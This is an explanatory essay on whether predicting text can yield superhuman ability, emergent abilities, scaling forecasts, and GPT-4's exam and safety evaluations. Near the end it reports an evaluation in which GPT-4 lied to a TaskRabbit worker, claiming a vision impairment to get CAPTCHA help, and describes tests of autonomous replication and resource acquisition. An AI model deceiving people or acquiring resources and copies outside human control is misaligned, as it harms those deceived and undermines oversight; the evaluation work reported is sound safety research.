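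Branwen himself found the argument logically sound but "too much like a magic trick", because many methods solve intelligence in theory but would need impossibly large computers in practice. He thought training might take more text than exists, or the network might use up its capacity on surface detail. His 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, explained why the capacity problem is real. A fact such as the name of a capital city often helps with prediction, while a step of reasoning helps only occasionally, so a model will memorise a huge number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile.

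GPT-3 persuaded him because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* identifies this as the premise of the whole case for further scaling. A proof that perfect prediction requires intelligence does not show how close the next affordable model will get, so the enthusiasts had to extrapolate from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

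Branwen projected that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss from GPT-3's 1.73 to about 1.24, but he wrote that nobody knew what abilities this would bring. He also overstated GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. He wrote that the loss had halved, but his figure for GPT-2 was in bits and his figure for GPT-3 was in natural-log units. In the same unit, the loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73.

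### From the text to what caused it

In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever said that a network trained to predict the next word accurately in many different texts is learning a model of the world. In an interview the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction could at best match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that to compress the statistics of what people write, a model has to work out the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce those statistics.

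Sutskever then imagined asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and ability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he argued that a model that understands how character and ability shape behaviour could extrapolate from the people it has read about. When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of ordinary people.

Sutskever put limits on this extrapolation, saying the method should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He also thought it quite likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, would not take exactly this form. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that would give way to another age of research.

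Janus called a predictor of text a simulator. A base model's voice depends on the prompt. It continues the opening of a physics lecture as a physicist would, and a post about the flat earth as a believer would. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text, called simulacra, to the objects those laws govern. By this analogy, a wrong answer from a base model shows that one character, set up by one prompt, got the question wrong, just as a failed physics exam reflects on the student and not on the laws of physics. Another prompt might produce a character who gets it right, so tests can easily underestimate what a model can do.

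Janus also argued that a simulator could at best learn everything its training texts together imply about how the world works. This is a higher limit than the knowledge of the best author, which would be the limit for a model that copied individual authors. For example, one document may give the melting point of an alloy and another the temperature inside a certain engine. A model that had learned from both could predict that the alloy would melt in that engine, even if no author had ever written this.

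As a precedent, janus pointed to the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learned from random behaviour and could still produce some of the best results in its field. The model trains on behaviour together with the resulting score, and users then ask it for a high score.

Janus also conceded that the idea might fail, because text might not contain enough information or because some of the necessary predictions might be too hard for networks of this kind to learn. A simulator doesn't need goals of its own, but the characters it simulates can have them, and this was one source of the fears of 2023.

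### Predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting human text can be much harder than imitating it, because a predictor has to give a high probability to the exact text that comes next, while an imitator only has to produce text of the right kind. He said that people confused the two tasks when they expected a model that learned the internet perfectly to be only as clever as a human, or perhaps as the cleverest human who had posted there. Many people expected this limit because humans wrote the text.

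His clearest example uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. Computing the hash of a password takes a fraction of a second, but there is no known practical way to work backwards from the output of a good hash function, other than to try one password after another. Imagine a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the password that produced it:

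- To write a line of the page, a person makes up a password, runs the function and puts the result first.
- To write a convincing fake of the page, an imitator can do exactly the same.
- To predict the page, a model sees the hash first and has to name the password.

If the passwords are eight random lowercase letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. A model that cannot reverse the function gives each the same probability and has a loss of ln(26⁸) ≈ 26.1 on the password. A model that could reverse it would have a loss of almost zero. So the lowest possible loss on this page requires an ability that no human has, although any programmer could have written the page.

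Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it requires knowing how the experiment will turn out. News stories describe events that no one foresaw. A writer may spend hours on a verse that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. People also make mistakes, and predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires understanding more than that person does. He concluded that predicting human text is harder than being human, but added that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than people in many ways.

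### What the argument proves

The hash example shows that human authorship does not limit how well a model could in principle predict human text. A model that kept lowering its loss would therefore eventually have to do things that people cannot.

The argument does not show that training will produce such a model. Suppose that the training text contains one password per billion tokens, in lists of hashes and their passwords. Learning to reverse the hash function would lower a model's average loss by 0.000000026. By DeepMind's formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.072, almost three million times as much, through many improvements that are easier to learn. Gradient descent also works by small corrections, each of which must improve the predictions a little. A network that has learned half of a method for reversing a hash function still predicts passwords no better than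 chance, so training would not reinforce what it has learned.

A reader of Yudkowsky's argument used a game to make a similar point, that the difficulty of a perfect score tells us little about players who are far from achieving one. Two people play rock paper scissors, and one of them sees the other's move in advance, but in encrypted form. To play perfectly, that player would have to break the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a player can ignore the encrypted message and still win a third of the time, which is unremarkable.

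Many other tasks, such as forecasting the weather or the stock market, also have a ceiling far above human ability, but nobody expects a weather model to become a general intelligence. Text covers almost everything people think about, so many kinds of knowledge can improve predictions of it. This makes text a better candidate than weather records for producing general abilities, which is a reason to try the experiment but doesn't prove that it will work.

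The scaling laws cannot settle the question either. If none of the models used to fit the formula has begun to learn a pattern, such as the link between a hash and its password, the fit counts that pattern as noise and includes it in the floor E. The lowest possible loss may therefore be below E, but extrapolating the curve cannot show whether larger models would approach it.

### A test in chess

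Chess players have numerical ratings, which make it possible to test whether a model that learns only from people can outplay them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. They did not give the models the rules or a view of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

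The models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. The gains appeared only at a low temperature. This setting makes a model choose its most probable options more often than the probabilities it assigns them. At the lowest temperature tested, 0.001, the model almost always played the move it considered most likely.

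Suppose, for example, that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 10% choose each of six different blunders. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. In effect the players vote, and the best move wins because their mistakes are split among the six blunders.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that faithful copying can never beat the best expert in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. This is because the copy's average score is the average of the experts' scores. They left open whether a model could do better by working out which experts to trust.

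These results partly support Sutskever, since prediction plus a simple change in sampling produced a better player than any in the data. But voting can only correct mistakes that differ from player to player, so a misconception shared by most players remains. The researchers attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. Its rating was also modest in absolute terms. Stockfish, a standard chess program, was rated 1552 at its easiest setting in the same tests.

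Prompting a model with the desired result may also let it play better than the average player in its training data. Some game records give the result before the moves. If a prompt states that White won, a model trained on such records could continue it with moves typical of a winner. The Decision Transformer uses the same approach. The model's information about good moves would still come from human games.

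### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If the chance of an error is ε for each token, and every error ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer of n tokens is:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a perfect 200-token answer is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so 87% of such answers contain an error. For 1,000 tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is about 1 in 23,000.

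Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the calculation but think it misses the deeper problem. The calculation assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and fails only when it strings many predictions together. In that case, other software could check the answer and retry from the point where it went wrong, or the model could review its own work. The calculation also assumes that each position has one correct token and that no mistake can be repaired, which is rarely true of an essay or a computer program. The outcome also depends heavily on the error rate. At one error in 10,000 tokens, 98% of 200-token answers are perfect.

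Writing one token at a time also doesn't limit what a model could express, because by the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore be a perfect predictor of whole essays and plans. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether next-token training produces such a predictor.

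### A planning task that next-token training fails

Their test is a small maze, which they call a path-star graph. Several paths lead away from a central point and never meet. The model sees a list of all the links in random order, then the starting point and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Here is an example with two paths of three links each:

- Links: 61→18, 12→40, 7→33, 12→5, 40→7, 5→61
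- Start: 12
- Goal: 33
- Answer: 12, 40, 7, 33

The only hard decision is the first step, from 12 to either 40 or 5. It becomes easy if you work backward from the goal, because 33 comes after 7, 7 after 40, and 40 after 12. After the correct first step, there is only one way to continue.

Teacher forcing causes trouble here because it gives the model the correct beginning, "12, 40", when it has to predict the 7, so the model only has to find the link that starts with 40. It can predict every later step in the same way without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later steps and can learn to plan only from the first step.

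That is too little to learn from, because working back from the goal gives the right first step only if every stage is correct. If a network had to find the right combination of five operations, with ten candidates for each, it would have 100,000 combinations to search, and all the wrong ones would look equally bad. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of stages.

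Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 of these mazes. The models reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new mazes of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models followed the wrong path to its end almost every time, as expected if they had learned the cheat.

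Even models trained from scratch could learn the task when they had to write the path backwards, starting from the goal. The researchers also tried hiding the correct earlier steps during training, so that a model had to predict the whole path from the maze alone. This worked on some of the easier mazes, but usually the models could not learn even the training examples.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 2 million mazes and got the same failure, but found that it depends partly on how the maze is written. Ordinary next-token training succeeded in all 11 runs, even with five paths, if the links of each path stayed together in order and the question came before the maze. It failed in every run when the links were shuffled. Training a model to predict only the first step also failed, so the cheat does not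 block learning directly. The model lacks guidance on how to find that step.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still describes the task as a minimal textbook example of a problem that defeats next-token learning, because more data does not help but a simple change, predicting several tokens at once, does.

The result contradicts the idea that training on enough text must eventually teach a model everything that would help it predict. It is consistent with the claim that a low enough loss requires intelligence, because the failing models did not have a low loss. With five paths, their loss on the first step was ln 5 = 1.61, while a perfect predictor's would have been zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note that models can learn multi-step problems when the training text works through the steps before giving the answer. Some human text does this,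 such as worked solutions, but much of it omits the steps. They conjecture that stories could be hard to learn for the same reason as the maze, because a novelist may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first in the text.

### Should the GPT trend continue past human level?

In many fields AI has moved quickly from below human level to far above it, and passing human level usually marks no special point in its progress. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that language models are different. Because their skill at law or poetry comes from reproducing what people have written, he expects progress to slow somewhere near the level of the best human work. He considers it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-4 into the far superhuman range.

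He also points out that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which leaves plenty of room for recalling stored knowledge but little for new thought. In his example, an ideal predictor of all human writing would usually give the correct remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one, but a realistic network that has to answer immediately would almost always get it wrong.

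Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and imitation is the natural reply, since models are trained to predict, and prediction can keep improving past the human level. But his examples of superhuman prediction mostly involve rare text or require a lot of computation, where training has the least effect. At the levels of performance real models can reach, a model probably gains more from learning how people write and think than from surpassing them. Cotton-Barratt's argument is stronger on this point, though he describes where progress should become harder, not where it must stop.

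A model near the human level in every field would still be unlike any human, because it would combine the knowledge of many specialists and could work much faster than they do. Cotton-Barratt accepts that speed alone could transform the world. He also thinks that further training for particular tasks, or software that breaks problems into steps and prompts the model for each, could eventually lead to strong superintelligence. He therefore objects to the strong claim about base models but not to the middle one, which allows for such additions.

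### "The solution to alignment is"

In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made the broader objection that pretraining makes a model approximate the distribution of text on the web, which contains no superintelligent behaviour, so a better approximation will not contain any either. A half-trained model might even generalise beyond its data in some useful respect, then lose this as it learned to match the data more closely. Similarly, children learning English often say "goed" because they have learned the rule for the past tense, and stop once they have learned the exception.

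His test case is the prompt "The solution to alignment is". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, and nobody has solved it for superintelligent AI. Even if a model had somehow computed the solution, it would also have learned that people constantly describe the problem as unsolved. The most likely continuation would therefore be a remark about how hard the problem is, or somebody's favourite proposal. The true solution would be an unlikely continuation, and a better predictor would give it an even lower probability.

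If a user tried a cleverer prompt, such as the first page of a textbook from 2050 that explains how researchers solved alignment, a good predictor would write like the people who produce such text on today's web. These are science fiction writers, cranks and people discussing how to prompt language models. Sutskever's question about what a person of great wisdom would do has the same problem, because the people who write answers to such questions are not unusually wise themselves.

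The two sides agree about what a good predictor does with text like its training data, but disagree about prompts with no real precedent, such as a textbook from 2050. A model might treat the textbook as something a person today made up, or it might accept the premise and work out what a real textbook from 2050 would contain. Sutskever and janus expect a model that has learned how the world works to be able to follow the premise, while Millidge expects it to recognise the fiction. No document from 2050 exists to train on, so the loss never favours either response. The argument from prediction therefore cannot settle the disagreement, and the answer may differ from one model to another.

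Training a model to follow instructions does not remove the problem. The model then predicts what whoever wrote the example answers would say, rather than what a random person on the web would. But that writer doesn't know how to solve alignment either, and would probably reply that it is difficult and that experts disagree.

An unlikely answer is also hard to draw out, and the difficulty can be measured in bits. If the model gives the true solution a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, a user who kept sampling would need about 10³⁰ attempts and would have to recognise the solution when it appeared. A better prompt can raise the probability, but it has to supply the missing 100 bits, and Millidge suspects that a user who could write such a prompt would already have most of the answer.

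Janus had proposed having a model simulate how people find answers, rather than asking it for the answer directly. The model could, for example, simulate a long and careful discussion among researchers who test each other's ideas. Each step would be the kind of text that people write, and the steps might add up to something that nobody has written. This is more plausible than the 2050 textbook, but the model must keep a long argument coherent, and somebody still has to judge the result.

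Even a perfect learner might not find the solution in the text. Millidge points out that many explanations can fit the same data, especially when it comes from millions of authors and is full of noise. Scientists rule explanations out by running experiments. A model in pretraining can't choose what to observe, but it can read about experiments people have already done, and for much of science this may be enough. For a question nobody has tested, a perfect predictor would spread its probability over all the remaining explanations, and more computation would not narrow them down.

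Millidge thinks models should be able to derive new knowledge by combining what different people have written, and that they may already contain discoveries nobody has drawn out. He also says the outcome depends on the data. A model trained to predict the work of superintelligent authors could well become superintelligent, but no such authors exist. Reinforcement learning gets around part of this problem, but only where a person or program can tell which of the model's attempts are good. A program can check a sum, for example, but it can't judge a proposed solution to alignment.

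## 2022 to 2023: unforeseen abilities and the release of GPT-4

Researchers studied how the abilities of existing models had changed with size, because arguments about prediction could not show what the next larger model would be able to do. In 2022, two papers reported that some abilities were almost absent in small models and then appeared in large ones. In 2023, researchers at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, during this dispute. The company had forecast the model's loss and part of its coding ability from much smaller models, but it published no forecast for most of what GPT-4 could do.

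### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a new ability may barely change it, as in the example of the hashed passwords. Even someone who could forecast the loss perfectly could not tell from it which abilities a model would have.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, gave three examples from other developers' models:

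| Ability | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion parameters, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

They argued that this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities was risky. A lower loss usually brings better results on average, so a company can estimate what it will get for its money, which encourages it to build larger models. But it can't tell in advance which abilities it will release, and some of them may be harmful.

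Testing the finished model only partly solves this, because users can type anything, and an ability may stay unknown until somebody tries it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, performance stays close to chance up to some size and then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the results of the smaller models. These are some of the sizes at which they found that abilities appeared:

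| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where popular beliefs are false | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
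| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA and PaLM were Google's models. Researchers had already misjudged the last ability in the table, which a test called Word in Context measures. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test when given a single example, and OpenAI suspected that this was because it reads text only from left to right. OpenAI suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, beat chance once Google had made it large enough. A model's failure at one size was therefore weak evidence that models of the same design would never succeed.

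Small experiments could also mislead developers about a training method. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but it improved a model with 68 billion. A developer who tested it only on small models would have abandoned a method that later became standard.

However, an ability that first appears in a large model may later appear in smaller ones. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had not, although it was smaller and took less compute to train. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and changes in design might explain this. Other researchers soon got instruction fine-tuning to work in an 11-billion-parameter model.

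Wei and colleagues pointed to dozens of tasks that no model could yet do as candidates for the next jump in ability, and warned that risks such as unintended deception might emerge in the same way. They also found that on six tasks where small models scored close to chance, the loss on the correct answers was already falling as the models grew, which suggested that the jumps were less sudden than they looked.

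### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this clue into a general explanation. A model may improve steadily at each part of a task, while the test gives credit only when every part is right.

Take a task with ten steps, and suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. As in LeCun's argument about long answers, the chance that it completes the whole task is p¹⁰. If L is the loss on each step, then p = e^(−L) and the chance of completing the task is e^(−10L). In this invented series, each model has half the loss per step of the one before:

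| Model | Loss per step | Chance of getting a step right (p) | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of completing the task (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.347 | 71% | 7.1 | 3% |
| C | 0.173 | 84% | 8.4 | 18% |
| D | 0.087 | 92% | 9.2 | 42% |
| E | 0.043 | 96% | 9.6 | 65% |

The loss falls smoothly, and the average number of correct steps rises by less each time. But someone who looked only at the last column would see an ability appear almost from nothing. A short test makes the effect stronger. On 100 questions, model A has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it would seem to lack the ability. A gap between model sizes also makes the effect stronger. When the Stanford researchers did their tests, the public could use GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters but none in between, which is like testing model A and then model D.

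Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, performance improved steadily rather than in jumps. Even under the strict marking, the smallest models did better than chance when tested on many more questions. The simple calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they are not, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as it predicts.

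They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the published examples. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under only two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also created jumps on purpose, using small networks that reconstruct images. These networks improved smoothly with size, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off.

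Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the findings could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable new abilities. But the paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities even if some of the reported ones are mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as hard to predict.

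The explanation also removes less of the danger than the word "mirage" suggests. All-or-nothing scoring suits many tasks, because a program that crashes at the ninth of ten steps is useless, and a break-in that fails at that step may do little harm. Going from model B to model D would matter a great deal in practice, even if the underlying improvement were smooth. Partial credit can give early warning of such a change, but only if somebody has already thought of the ability, built a test for it and run it on smaller models.

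### Why multiple-choice scores stayed hard to predict

A smooth score can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability among all the ways the text could continue.
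2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The tester takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and marks it right or wrong.

The first quantity follows compute closely. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of this probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the second step, only about 40% had a correlation that high, and the third step reduced the share further.

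Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each.

As models improve, the probabilities of the right and wrong options tend to rise together, perhaps because the models are learning what kind of answer fits the question. But for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude, and these differences don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may make the model get one question wrong but have no effect on its score on another.

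The Brier score does not solve this problem, because testers calculate it after discarding the unlisted answers. In the earlier paper, LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when its performance was measured with this same score. Choosing a less strict score can therefore make past results look gradual without making future ones much easier to predict.

### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Forecasters can also skip the probabilities and fit a curve to the test scores themselves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training runs and twelve benchmarks. With a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a simple formula fitted the scores well:

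−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2.

The ten-step example gives a formula of the same shape. In that example, −ln Q is ten times the loss per step, so if that loss follows a power law in compute, −ln Q does too. The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%.

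Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also tried the more common two-stage method, which predicts the probability of the correct answer from compute and then converts it into a score. Its average errors were between 4 and 5 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula in the same comparison. The two-stage curves often fitted the small models better, but errors in the first stage grew in the second.

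Benchmark scores are more predictable than the debate in 2022 implied, but mainly after an ability has begun to show. The researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because the results were too noisy to fit. Their formula can therefore predict how quickly a model will improve at something it can already do a little, but they can't fit it to a set of models that all score at chance. The formula also depends on the training data. When the team trained models only on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, the models' scores on coding and maths stayed at chance.

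The predictions also covered a fairly small range. The largest run used about an eighth as much compute as GPT-3, and the study included no training after pretraining.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had used similar formulas for GPT-4 more than two years earlier, over a much wider range of compute. Adjusting a training run of that size by trial and error was impractical, so OpenAI's engineers wanted methods that would behave the same way at every scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two main forecasts they made.

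The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run, and the forecast was very accurate.

The second prediction was of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests of whether the model's code works. OpenAI worked from models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than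 expected on the easiest group.

The result was impressive, but it had the same limit as the Apple study. OpenAI could fit its formula only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, because it could not estimate a success rate for problems that the small models never solved. The test also covered a narrow skill that OpenAI already knew how to measure.

GPT-4 also broke a trend. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision based on the odds, ignoring how it turned out. Someone who accepts a 95% chance of losing $100 for a 5% chance of winning $10 has made a bad decision even if they win. Accuracy on this task had fallen as OpenAI's models grew, but it rose with GPT-4. OpenAI gave this as an example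 of an ability that remained hard to predict, and wrote that accurate forecasts of future abilities were important for safety.

Others could not check or extend these forecasts because OpenAI, citing competition and safety, did not reveal GPT-4's size, training data or training compute. The company's chart of the loss shows each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### The exam results

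The public paid more attention to exams than to forecasts. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a range of tests written for people, without training it specifically for any of them. Its results were much better than GPT-3.5's on some exams and no better on others:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 213 out of 400 (10th percentile) | 298 out of 400 (90th percentile) |
| LSAT, for law school | 40th percentile | 88th percentile |
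| GRE, verbal | 63rd percentile | 99th percentile |
| GRE, writing | 54th percentile | 54th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC (marked from 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (marked from 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school maths contest | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 |
| Hard programming problems from LeetCode | 0 out of 45 | 3 out of 45 |

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Some exam questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also marked each exam without those questions and reported the lower score.

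GPT-4's base model did about as well on exams as the finished one, so OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass them came mainly from pretraining. This was the best evidence so far that predicting text could produce abilities people value. Post-training made more difference on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are often popular sayings or misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test, and most of the improvement came after training on human feedback. The base model's confidence in its answers had also closely matched how often it was right, but that training made the match much worse.

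GPT-4's bar exam score became its best-known result. Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who ran the test, reported a score of 297. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, this was well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted that GPT-4 had improved greatly but disputed the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure of 90 matches charts from the February exam in Illinois, which many people take because they failed in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates there were repeating it. Martínez estimated GPT-4's position in other groups:

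| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone taking the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper gives both figures for the whole exam among people who passed.)

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original team had marked the essays, so even the total of 298 is uncertain. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But his choice of comparison group is reasonable, since testing whether GPT-4 matches lawyers requires comparing it with people who become lawyers. The exam also measures only part of what a lawyer does, and a model trained on a huge amount of legal text has an advantage over people who aren't allowed to bring notes.

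The percentiles also made the improvement over GPT-3.5 look more dramatic. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher on a 400-point scale, but because candidates' scores are bunched in the middle, this moved it from the 10th percentile to the 90th by OpenAI's figures.

### Could GPT-4 act on its own?

An exam doesn't show whether a model could do harm without human help. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 experts look for dangerous behaviour, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risks and the long-term risks of AI. An early version had given instructions for making a dangerous chemical at home, for example, and the experts' work led OpenAI to collect new training data to make the model refuse such requests.

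OpenAI also gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human control. The same testing team, which had by then become METR, later published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The report calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation, and defines it as gaining resources, making copies and adapting to new obstacles. The researchers thought that a system with this ability could have far-reaching effects that would be hard to anticipate.

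In one trial, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The trial showed that the model could tell a useful lie during a task, but not that it could carry out a long plan alone.

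OpenAI reported ARC's overall finding that the versions it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. In these preliminary experiments, ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task, which might have made it more capable, and did not test the final version. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the final version. ARC's own account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), appeared on 17 March 2023, three days after the release. In it, Barnes, who led the testing, wrote that current systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

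Such results are better evidence about the model tested than about the next one. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on similar tasks. GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts but completed some of the smaller steps. Strict scoring can hide progress here, as it does in arithmetic. A model with a 60% chance of getting each of ten steps right would complete the whole task only 0.6% of the time, and would more likely than not fail 100 times in a row. If the chance per step rose to 90%, it would succeed about one time in three. Success rates on the separate steps would therefore give earlier warning than the overall result.

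### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper

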